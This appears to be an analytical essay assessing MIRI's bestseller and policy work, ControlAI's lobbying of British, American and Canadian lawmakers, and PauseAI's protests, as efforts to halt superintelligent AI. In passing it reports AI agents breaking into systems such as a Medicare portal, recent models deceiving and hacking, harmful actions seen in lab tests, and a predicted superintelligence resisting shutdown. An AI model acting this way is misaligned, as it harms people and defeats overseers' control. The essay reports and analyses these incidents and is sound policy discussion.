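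According to the forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, the book reached seventh place among all nonfiction and eighth among hardcovers. One reader asked what the ranking meant, since the book had few Amazon reviews, and another replied that bookshops use the list to decide what to stock. In its year-end appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) gave the ranking but not the number of copies sold, and said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it had earned. Interviews reached more people, with millions of views in total.

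MIRI described journalists' reactions as often polarised, and the sceptics often focused on the tone. Kevin Roose began his New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), by recalling that Yudkowsky had put the chance of AI killing him at 99.5%. Kraus opened his review for Lawfare with an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Lawfare covers national security law, and national security specialists were among the advisers MIRI most wanted to convince. Fourteen months after the book's publication, Williams (2026) still complained about the "hyperbolic" title in *Book review*, a post on an environmental blog.

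### Legislators, papers and money

In November 2025 Bourgon testified about superintelligence to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. ControlAI says its own work led to those hearings. Several members of the US Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a hearing in January 2026 and cited it in February when he announced a bill to keep AI controllable. MIRI welcomed the bill but noted that it was purely domestic. Sherman had taken MIRI's blunt message seriously but proposed a much more modest measure, as MIRI had predicted politicians would.

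By March, Yudkowsky and Soares had joined other researchers in briefing Senator Sanders, who released a video of the meeting. On 30 April he hosted an online forum on the existential threat of AI and called for countries to cooperate as they had on nuclear weapons. He proposed his ban in September.

The technical governance team wrote research that legislators could read after meetings. In a May 2025 research agenda, Barnett and Scher compared four ways the world might handle advanced AI, including light regulation much like today's and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's projects. They judged that only a halt, with the off switch that makes it possible, avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The draft agreement followed in November. Members of the team also helped with the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and Scher spoke about verification to the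 UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. The team had six papers at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference in 2026.

In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, partly to learn whether its past donors would fund communications and policy work. Its goal was $6 million, and it raised just over $1.8 million plus $1.6 million in matching funds. It still went ahead with its planned expansion, and by June it had reported further generous donations. Its 2026 budget of about $8 million allotted $3.2 million to outreach and $2.3 million to research, which is now largely about governance. By March the communications team had grown from 5 people to 13.

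By June the enlarged team was running AI StopWatch, a daily news service. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), it covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction, in the hope that readers who come for the other subjects will also listen to MIRI's concerns about extinction. MIRI has not softened that message, but it no longer relies on presenting it to people on first contact.

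### Whether bluntness costs allies

"Will some people be turned off? Maybe," Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025) in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, adding that somebody had to say what was happening and see how the world responded.

Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* included a passage about air strikes on rogue data centres, and the reaction surprised the people who had worked on the article. One of them, who later joined MIRI, has called the wording a mistake. Better phrasing would not have changed the meaning, since MIRI's draft agreement also allows force as a last resort.

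One commenter on the 2024 announcement objected to MIRI building its case on the claim that alignment is extremely hard. If researchers then made progress, or only seemed to outsiders to have made it, MIRI would lose so much credibility, the commenter argued, that nobody would listen to its other warnings about AI. Another commenter replied that MIRI was right to say what it believed, and that if it proved wrong, people ought to trust it less on other questions too. Someone defending MIRI's choice agreed, and pointed out that Yudkowsky's talks and articles also rely on other arguments.

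That answer is honest, but MIRI's mistake would still hurt other people who warn about AI. In Anthropic's tests, the models of late 2026 took severely harmful actions less often than their predecessor, which is the kind of ambiguous progress the commenter had in mind.

The argument about tone also treats two choices as one. A campaigner can bluntly call for a worldwide halt without putting the chance of extinction at 99.5%. MIRI does both because its leaders believe both. But if a 10% risk is enough to justify a halt, as Scher and colleagues argue, the higher number adds little to the case for stopping and is the easiest claim for critics to attack.

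### MIRI's record as a forecaster

A legislator who cannot check MIRI's reasoning may look at its past predictions instead. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

Commenters on the communications strategy made more specific criticisms. One said Yudkowsky had mocked the neural networks that now dominate the field, played down the importance of computing power, and expected a small group to write a program that would improve itself into AGI, "brain in a box in a basement" style. Older MIRI thought experiments featured machines that granted wishes in disastrously literal ways, whereas today's chatbots usually understand what people mean.

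A defender of MIRI replied that chatbots refute its predictions about superintelligence only if they are a good guide to how a superintelligence will work. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, has argued that the type of AI never mattered to Yudkowsky's case. Yudkowsky thought that alignment would be hard even for a program its makers fully understood, so he thinks the problem is worse with modern networks, which nobody understands. The employee also says that MIRI foresaw the deception and hacking by recent models.

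This defence is reasonable for the claim that alignment is hard, but weaker for the claim that extinction is nearly certain. Being that sure about every possible kind of AI requires a very good general theory of minds, and someone with such a theory might have been expected to foresee neural networks.

MIRI's errors about timing have gone in both directions. The nanotechnology forecast was far too early, but some at MIRI underestimated the pace of AI, since GPT-4 was more capable than they had expected. More recent forecasts are too cautious to score. In a September 2024 briefing, MIRI (2024) was uncomfortable ruling out superintelligence within the next year or two, and would have been surprised if it was still several decades away. The two years have passed without superintelligence, but that doesn't contradict the forecast because it excluded so little.

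### Whether candour worked

In December 2025 MIRI thought it too early to judge the book's impact with confidence, but reported that its conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year before and that journalists now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. These are the impressions of people who wanted the book to succeed. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 interview with Soares from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, gives a different impression. It introduces him as the man who kept warning about extinction after everybody else had moved on. A bestseller and months of interviews had evidently not restored the alarm of 2023.

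The alarm returned that summer, and most accounts attribute it to events outside MIRI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) credited the unsettling advances of the previous weeks. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) linked the British and American bills to growing fears of systems escaping human control. When MIRI announced that the global conversation on AI had begun, it pointed to Coxon's resignation, the calls from AI companies' chief executives and employees for a possible slowdown, and the rogue AI incidents.

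The best evidence for candour is the order of events with Sanders. MIRI's leaders briefed him and he took up the subject in public before any of the summer's break-ins came to light, so those incidents cannot explain his interest. They may explain the timing of his bill, since his announcement referred to the Hugging Face attack. Other researchers besides Yudkowsky and Soares also attended the briefing.

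Coxon's warning was as blunt as anything MIRI has written, and it reached a huge audience, which counts against the advice to stay moderate. But he was an insider who had given up shares to speak, while Yudkowsky has been saying much the same for twenty years, so Coxon's position may have mattered more than his wording.

Only a comparison could separate these effects, and MIRI has begun to measure them. Its December 2025 appeal included plans to hire someone to find out which arguments work, and in June it cited a survey of a Harvard audience before and after a talk by Soares. A stronger test would give similar audiences a blunt or a moderate version of the same talk and survey them again some months later. This would still miss any officials who declined a meeting because of the book's title.

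## ControlAI's campaign among lawmakers

ControlAI writes directly to lawmakers to ask for meetings, whereas MIRI hoped that a bestseller would reach them through their advisers and voters. ControlAI's staff ask each lawmaker they meet to sign a public statement, which gives the campaign a result that is easier to count than a change in an audience's opinions.

### From a cold email to a bill

ControlAI began its British campaign at the end of 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. A staff of about three approached every lawmaker, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked them to sign. Supporters could then speak in public, call for a debate or sponsor legislation, and ControlAI offered them advice and drafts.

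Alex Sobel has gone further than any other MP in supporting the campaign. He signed the statement, and in March 2026 he tabled an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. In September he introduced ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped draft the bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which describes a national ban as the first step towards an international agreement. By January 2026 the House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence and extinction, and ControlAI credits both to its campaign.

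ControlAI starts with people who know nothing about the subject because it thinks ignorance is a bigger obstacle for governments than disagreement. When the campaign began, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. ControlAI calls this an "awareness gap". It expects a halt to be expensive, and thinks governments will accept the expense only if lawmakers understand the danger well enough to stay committed when the economy or the political mood changes. Its staff say that lawmakers who had never heard of the risk often become supporters by the end of a meeting.

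Lawmakers with no settled opinion are easier to persuade, partly because they have no earlier position to retract. But they have heard only one side, so the next meeting might change their minds again, and the AI industry holds many more meetings than ControlAI. Between October 2024 and December 2025, British ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and others who favour the technology, and about one with ControlAI. These figures leave out most of ControlAI's briefings, which are mainly for backbenchers, the members who hold no government post. It has also briefed the Prime Minister's office. However, ministers largely decide which bills get enough time to pass.

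Members of the public support the briefings by writing to their representatives. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people had used ControlAI's online tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which directly produced an estimated five to ten signatures, while about half of the briefings produced one. Messages may still make lawmakers more willing to accept a meeting or to speak out afterwards, because they show that voters care, but nobody has measured that effect.

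### Results in four countries

By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 British parliamentarians had signed. Ninety-three of them sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

Among lawmakers who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed afterward. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce at most about 80 signatures, so about 45 signatories probably signed by email or before their meeting began. They would have agreed before anyone briefed them, although ControlAI wants lawmakers to understand the danger deeply.

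Half of the lawmakers ControlAI met said yes, but those who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. ControlAI therefore cannot expect to win over half of the rest of parliament.

The other national campaigns are newer and smaller. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, in about nine months. ControlAI has one staff member in Germany and one in Canada, who together had briefed more than 100 lawmakers by March 2026, twice as many as two months earlier.

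The Canadian campaign has grown fastest since then. Samuel, who runs it and posts as Ishual, previously worked on AI safety in Yoshua Bengio's research group. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026), he reported on 27 November that he had briefed over 135 lawmakers since July 2025, each for at least half an hour. They included more than 100 of the roughly 335 members of the House of Commons. The Canadian statement became public in June, and more than 40 parliamentarians now support it.

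### Comparison with other British campaigns

In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author, both members of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community, compared ControlAI's campaign in Britain with eight other campaigns. They judged it among the fastest and most efficient in recent British political history and recommended giving ControlAI more money. They acknowledge that they are not independent. Torchbearer works with ControlAI, ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer, and ControlAI commented on a draft.

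They chose the eight for variety, and several are hard to compare with ControlAI. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months through an online form. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, has spent 40 years building membership of informal parliamentary groups. The Conservative Environment Network and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group recruited within one party.

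That leaves three campaigns that, like ControlAI's, asked MPs of any party to back a particular position. The table gives the authors' figures and monthly averages calculated from them.

| Campaign | What lawmakers backed | Signatories | Period | Signatories a month | MPs a month | Staff working on parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | About 2.9 | About 3 |
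| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 246 | About 5.5 years | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the European Union | 87 | About 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 | 3 to 5 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10 to 20 |

ControlAI does well when the count of lawmakers it has recruited includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. But it has recruited MPs, who can vote out a government, at the same average rate as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. The paper's claim that ControlAI had fewer resources than any comparable campaign is also doubtful, because Zero Hour had fewer people working on parliament.

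A campaign usually signs up its most willing supporters first, so comparing ControlAI's 16-month average with another campaign's average over five and a half years favors ControlAI. It would be fairer to compare the campaigns at the same age.

The paper's argument about novelty is stronger. When the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Zero Hour started after parliament had declared a climate emergency. ControlAI had no such advantage, and few people in Britain had heard of superintelligence as a danger. The Big Ask had some of the same disadvantage, since no country had yet passed a binding climate law. It won one in three and a half years, with far more staff and about 200,000 letter writers.

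The paper also rates the commitment ControlAI asks for as high, the same as Zero Hour's. Its example of a high commitment is publicly backing specific legislation, which Zero Hour's supporters did, whereas ControlAI's signatories had backed no particular bill by May. Signing a warning about extinction may have felt risky in early 2025, but it is a different kind of risk from promising to support a law.

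### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

In ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, signatories note that scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. They praise specialised AI but declare that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They call on the government to keep its promise to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

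None of this demands a ban, so a lawmaker could sign in the hope of compulsory safety tests, after which companies would go on developing more powerful models. In the last sentence, signatories ask ministers only to do what they had already promised, which makes the statement easier for a Labour MP to support.

The claim that superintelligence would compromise national security, not just that it might, is harder to reconcile with regulation alone. Anyone who accepts it has to explain why a company should be allowed to build superintelligence under licence. ControlAI can therefore present a ban as the natural next step for its signatories. It already asks the public to go further than the statement does, through an online tool for asking MPs to support legislation prohibiting superintelligence.

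Des Browne, a former defence secretary, is one of the signatories. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, he argued that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then assemble countries to ban it everywhere. He pointed out that a nuclear weapon cannot copy itself or resist being switched off. He also thought that AI sovereignty, the government's phrase for national control over the technology, required a ban.

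According to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, leads the parliamentary campaign. She defined success as formal recognition of the threat, guardrails, and "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". She too worries about extinction and wants global regulation. But a government could do all three without banning anything, and depending on how it spent the money, the investment could add another competitor to the race that Browne wants to end. Arguments about sovereignty appeal to both, which helps ControlAI collect signatures but makes it harder to know what the signatories support.

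A letter sent on 11 September 2026 is a better measure of support for a ban. In it, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). They also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement.

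If all of them had come from the 93 Westminster signatories of May, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the 93 would not have signed the September letter. The true overlap is probably smaller, since the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin, for example, signed the letter but is not on ControlAI's list of supporters. But someone who did not sign in September may still favour a ban. A majority of those who signed for regulation may well support prohibition, but that majority is only about one in twenty members of the two Houses.

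lgonza and the co-author describe the Canadian campaign as one to prohibit superintelligence. About 30% of the Canadian lawmakers whom Samuel briefed have publicly supported the statement, compared with nearly half in Britain. ControlAI may lose some supporters by asking for a ban, although the Canadian statement has been public for only six months and the two countries differ in other ways.

Neither figure shows how lawmakers would vote. Labour MPs who signed the letter risked little, but voting for the bill would mean defying the government, which opposes it. The bill has not become law. The Commons scheduled its second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November.

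### An emergency switch

ControlAI first tried to change the law with the amendment of March 2026, sponsored by 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. Sobel defended it on national security grounds, telling *The Telegraph* that the harm from superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike".

Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the record of a Commons debate on 16 June, gives the full text. The amendment would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or the AI systems running in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

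- Someone or something has compromised an important computer network.
- An AI system helped to cause this, whether or not it acted on its own.
- The result is a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe loss of life.

The minister would have to report to parliament within seven days. If officials stepped in to enforce the rules, a data centre's operator could ask the High Court for relief. Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they could not reopen until they had taken steps to prevent a repeat.

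A ministerial power to shut down AI systems would be used only once a danger had appeared, which fits badly with ControlAI's case for stopping early. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel wrote that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would resist being shut down. If he is right, a minister could use the power against weaker systems but not against a superintelligence.

The wording is also too narrow, because it covers only emergencies caused by AI systems that people or essential services in Britain can use. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was an internal research system, so a minister might have no power over a similar agent that caused much greater harm. The definition would need to include models still in training or testing, where several of the incidents of 2026 began.

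Peers took up the idea of an AI kill switch in September, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). The government rejected it within days. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available abroad, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report. ControlAI agrees that no country can solve the problem alone, so it wants a treaty, but it thinks national laws can help bring one about.

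In October the government tabled its own clause for the same bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the clause would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This is much closer to the binding regulation the 125 had asked for than to a ban. Signatories who wanted only regulation might now think the government is keeping its promise, and ControlAI would have to persuade them again.

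### Against waiting for another warning shot

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote in *TIME* on 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar published their American bill. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

Miotti's word "another" implies that warnings have already come, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI argue that a clear warning may never come. Miotti therefore needs to show that governments have seen enough to justify a halt, but he does not need to predict how a superintelligence would hide its intentions.

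The month before, ControlAI had set out some of its evidence in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026). OpenAI had said it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework, in one of its models. Days later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for deciding when a model reached that level. Bilge and Miotti took this as evidence that nobody is prepared. It is also a good argument against voluntary triggers, because a company that sets the condition can also reorganise the people who check it.

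The argument is weaker against triggers that governments control. OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some of its training that same week, so the company had not simply ignored the danger. Strong hacking ability does not show that a superintelligence would escape control. An official could accept every incident of 2026 as a warning and conclude that AI companies need stricter security and outside inspectors.

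Miotti's other argument is aimed at governments that do not want to give up an advantage. In June, Miotti (2026) argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A government that expects to control the technology will not believe it poses that risk, so the argument depends on the briefings having first persuaded it otherwise.

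The timing of ControlAI's results gives some support to both sides. All 125 signatures of May 2026 came before the summer's break-ins became public, so lawmakers will back regulation without a shock. The letter supporting a ban came six weeks after Anthropic disclosed its first break-ins and three days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when the danger was in the news. Sobel had promised his bill before the resignation, but it is impossible to say how many of the letter's 70 signatories would have signed without the news coverage. ControlAI could find out by recording at each briefing whether the lawmaker supports regulation, a ban or neither, and asking again after the coverage has died down.

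## PauseAI's mass movement

A lawmaker whom ControlAI has convinced may still do nothing, because few voters ask about superintelligence and the AI industry lobbies hard against restrictions. PauseAI wants to get more voters to raise the issue. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and his colleague Matilda da Rui set out the plan in a long fundraising appeal in mid-2026.

### Voters first, then a treaty

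PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for an international treaty because PauseAI expects no company or country to stop developing AI alone. A company that stopped would give up profit, and a country would give up power. A few countries usually start such treaties and others join later. PauseAI cites as precedents the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

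PauseAI also describes a shortcut, which is to lobby Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the governments with power over them. Nearly all the chips used for training depend on Nvidia, which designs them, and on the other two companies, so if any of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to stop. But these companies profit from the race too, and developers would still have the chips they already own. A government that forced ASML to stop would take a large loss alone, and PauseAI does not expect any country to do that.

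Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI, more or less believes it, and goes back to the subjects her constituents write about. They say they met this problem in February 2026 at their conference in the Parliament, where Saskia Bricmont, an MEP, agreed with them but asked for more public support. This is one politician's response, and asking for public support can be a polite way of declining.

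They think a treaty needs five things:

- A public mandate visible enough that leaders gain by signing.
- Agreement among experts and other influential people that pausing is the responsible choice.
- Enough political will in several major powers to make refusal unattractive.
- A technical and legal framework that is ready to use.
- People who can turn a sudden event into political action.

PauseAI works on building a public mandate, political will and readiness for events. It mostly leaves expert agreement and the framework to others, including MIRI and ControlAI.

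Political will for a halt is hardest to build in the countries whose agreement matters most. PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, and China's government tolerates little independent protest. Da Rui and Fournes hope to build groups and partnerships in Asia, and note that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk. They think a country such as Britain could bring governments together, as it did for the first AI safety summit in 2023. Pressure on European politicians might therefore start negotiations, but it would give the American and Chinese governments little reason to sign an agreement.

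Many people who worry about AI think no movement could win a global pause. Da Rui and Fournes call the belief that nobody can stop the race a major reason nobody tries, and argue that organised voters would help any serious safety policy. They say they campaign for a pause because a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options".

The point about belief is right but limited. Governments that expect their rivals to refuse have less reason to negotiate, and visible movements in several countries could change that expectation, but they would not help inspectors find hidden chips. The point about other policies is a bigger concession than it seems, because a movement that won only better safety testing would count as useful, yet anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger would say it had failed.

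### Local groups and two organisations

PauseAI grows by having organisers train other organisers. By mid-2026 it had more than 15 national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. It had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, under a tenth of MIRI's budget for 2026 alone. Da Rui and Fournes warned that the money would run out in October. They wanted $300,000 a year to keep PauseAI running and about $1 million to expand it as planned.

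The French group is the strongest, with more than 100 paying members and its own paid staff. The German group has briefed over 40 members of the national parliament and persuaded 152 professors to sign a statement supporting red lines for AI. Twelve national groups joined a campaign around a summit in India. The campaign produced thousands of petition signatures and thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries.

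Most volunteers have never lobbied anyone. One Australian spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician. At the first meeting, a staff member said that no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer found this hard to believe because surveys showed widespread concern. The Australian group now shares sample emails and sends an experienced volunteer to a newcomer's first meeting. PauseAI also runs training conferences. One participant, in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, praised the lobbying practice and was surprised by how reasonable the strategy seemed.

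Da Rui and Fournes accept clumsy letters because they think representatives judge letters by their number and the effort behind them. They rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. PauseAI's online tool, however, lets a supporter send a personalised email in under a minute, which adds to the numbers but shows little commitment. Mass emails directly won ControlAI very few signatures in Britain. Meetings are probably more effective, but far fewer volunteers are willing to hold them.

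PauseAI Global writes the charter, coordinates international campaigns and can withdraw the PauseAI name from a national group. The national groups decide almost everything else. PauseAI US, which campaigns in the country with most of the leading AI companies, is separate from PauseAI Global. In mid-2026 it had three employees, one of whom said its top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts.

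Both organisations want a treaty. Elmore, who leads the American one, would accept oversight by the United Nations or a deal between the United States and China that others could join. She thinks a pause would also let independent scientists catch up, since companies have usually replaced a model by the time academics publish a study of it.

### From two protesters to a march on Downing Street

Only a handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest in May 2023. Two people attended its first protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office the same year, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). By 21 October 2023, the organisers had announced protests at seven sites in six countries, in *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) advertised another protest for 1 November at Bletchley Park, where governments were holding their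 first AI safety summit.

On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026). They demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harm AI already causes.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September brought far more attention. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up within days, and PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street on 15 September. According to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, volunteer Laiba Rehman helped organise an emergency protest after putting her astrophysics degree on hold because she feared extinction within two years.

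PauseAI UK's next big march went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper Ciudad CCS, and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), on a small AI news site, both put the crowd at about 1,000, but neither explains who counted. Mills adds that PauseAI called the march its largest rally. *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reported only "hundreds". The crowd was probably between several hundred and 1,000.

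*One year of PauseAI UK* claims that the group's protests double in size every seven months, and imagines a march of a million people that forces the prime minister to open talks on a global pause. Starting from 300 protesters in February, that rate would give about 700 in late November, which fits the reports. But the protests would not reach a million people until late 2032. A reader of the post also doubted that this growth would be fast enough, since superintelligence might arrive well before then.

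The September surge tested another part of the plan, which is to be ready for a sudden rush of support that only an existing movement can use. Da Rui and Fournes call this a "moment of the whirlwind", a phrase they borrow from the writers Mark and Paul Engler. PauseAI was ready enough to collect tens of thousands of names, but at most about one in twenty of those people marched ten weeks later. Some live far from London, and others may have written to a representative instead, but most of the new support has not yet become the kind of commitment Tilly had in mind.

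### Other marches, other demands

Several other protests took place in the same weeks, and newspaper readers could easily take them for one movement.

| Event in 2026 | Organisers | Demand | Would it stop frontier development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October, 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable, with labour, climate and civil rights groups | A freeze until the public and Congress set rules | Yes, in the United States, until the rules exist |
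| 14 November, Paris and three US cities | Stop the AI Race, with PauseAI's French group in Paris | A deal between Trump and Xi to end the AI race | Yes, if the deal covers training |
| 21 November, London | PauseAI UK | A treaty to pause training of the most advanced models | Yes, worldwide |
| 5 December, London | Pull the Plug, with Extinction Rebellion and others | More regulation and democratic control | Not necessarily |

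Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists founded Irreplaceable, which launched in August. KQED counted about two dozen people at Irreplaceable's San Francisco rally, where one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

Stop the AI Race is the group closest to PauseAI. In March it led nearly 200 people, including PauseAI members, through San Francisco, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). For November it planned simultaneous marches in Paris, San Francisco, New York and Washington, just before Trump was due at a summit with Xi Jinping in China. The Paris route led from the American embassy to the Chinese one, according to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA*, and so took the marchers' appeal to the two governments whose agreement PauseAI most needs.

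LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) names Pull the Plug as the organiser of the December march, which people often associate with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. The march had more than 30 partners, including Extinction Rebellion and Amnesty International UK, and hundreds of people came. The organisers blamed AI for environmental damage, copyright violations, job losses and disinformation. Their placards read "Stop AI before it stops us", but they demanded more regulation, which a government could introduce while companies went on training larger models.

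### What protests have won

Da Rui and Fournes cite good research on how movements recruit. A 1986 study by the sociologist Doug McAdam examined people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause. Ties to other participants and experience of organising best distinguished those who went from those who withdrew. The sociologist Damon Centola found that people need repeated contact with others they trust before they take a risky public position. Both findings support recruiting through local groups rather than advertising.

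These studies explain how a movement gains members, but not whether a government will meet its demands. On the second question, da Rui and Fournes rely mainly on Tilly, the Englers and the activist Bill Moyer, whose theory they call a practitioner's heuristic and "not a law".

The best-known evidence for non-violence comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that non-violent ones succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, partly because more people were willing to join them. But those campaigns set out to topple governments, end occupations or win independence. PauseAI wants rival governments to sign a treaty, and its supporters in Britain cannot vote out the Chinese government.

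Irreplaceable offers a closer comparison, the June 1982 rally in New York's Central Park, where about a million people demanded a freeze on nuclear weapons. The group says the American and Soviet governments then "stepped back from the brink". The rally was at least a thousand times larger than PauseAI's biggest march, but neither government adopted the freeze. Five years later they signed a treaty abolishing one class of missiles, and historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed.

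Some international bans needed no mass movement, as Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge in the case of human cloning. They argue that companies and governments have much stronger reasons to continue with AI, which only organised voters can overcome. That is plausible, but it also means that PauseAI needs to be much larger than the movements behind easier bans, and no successful case shows how large.

PauseAI's own results are small. Its British group organised an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which 60 policymakers signed. Coverage of the letter established that the company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have contributed to this, but Google might have done it anyway. The signatories were also policymakers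 rather than a large number of ordinary supporters, and they asked for much less than a pause.

### Whether to march with people who fear for their jobs

At the February march, Fournes told the crowd that they did "not agree on everything" but had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. Da Rui and Fournes report that in a discussion afterwards, people who had come because of present harms moved towards the demand for a pause. *One year of PauseAI UK* also treats the coalition as a success. PauseAI has since run an international campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which uses unemployment to start a conversation about extinction.

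Some supporters dislike mixing the warning about extinction with other complaints about AI. One marcher wrote in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) that everyone will die if companies build superintelligence, but was otherwise optimistic about AI and considered the complaints about water use "dumb". A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances, so his group brings every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction. Da Rui and Fournes also worry that the public will see PauseAI as hostile to technology. They say they keep their distance from general anti-AI feeling, which is hard to reconcile with marching beside Pull the Plug.

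The usual argument for a coalition is that it draws bigger crowds, but the London marches give this little support. More than 30 organisations together drew hundreds of people on 5 December, and PauseAI UK alone had drawn a crowd of at least similar size two weeks earlier. The reports are too vague for a close comparison, though, and Coxon's warning had helped PauseAI.

A larger danger is that governments could give PauseAI's partners what they want, such as clean power or compensation for lost jobs, without agreeing to a pause. A ban on autonomous weapons could still let companies train civilian models. Job loss is the partners' concern that fits best with PauseAI's, since more capable models threaten more occupations and a pause would slow both job losses and progress toward superintelligence.

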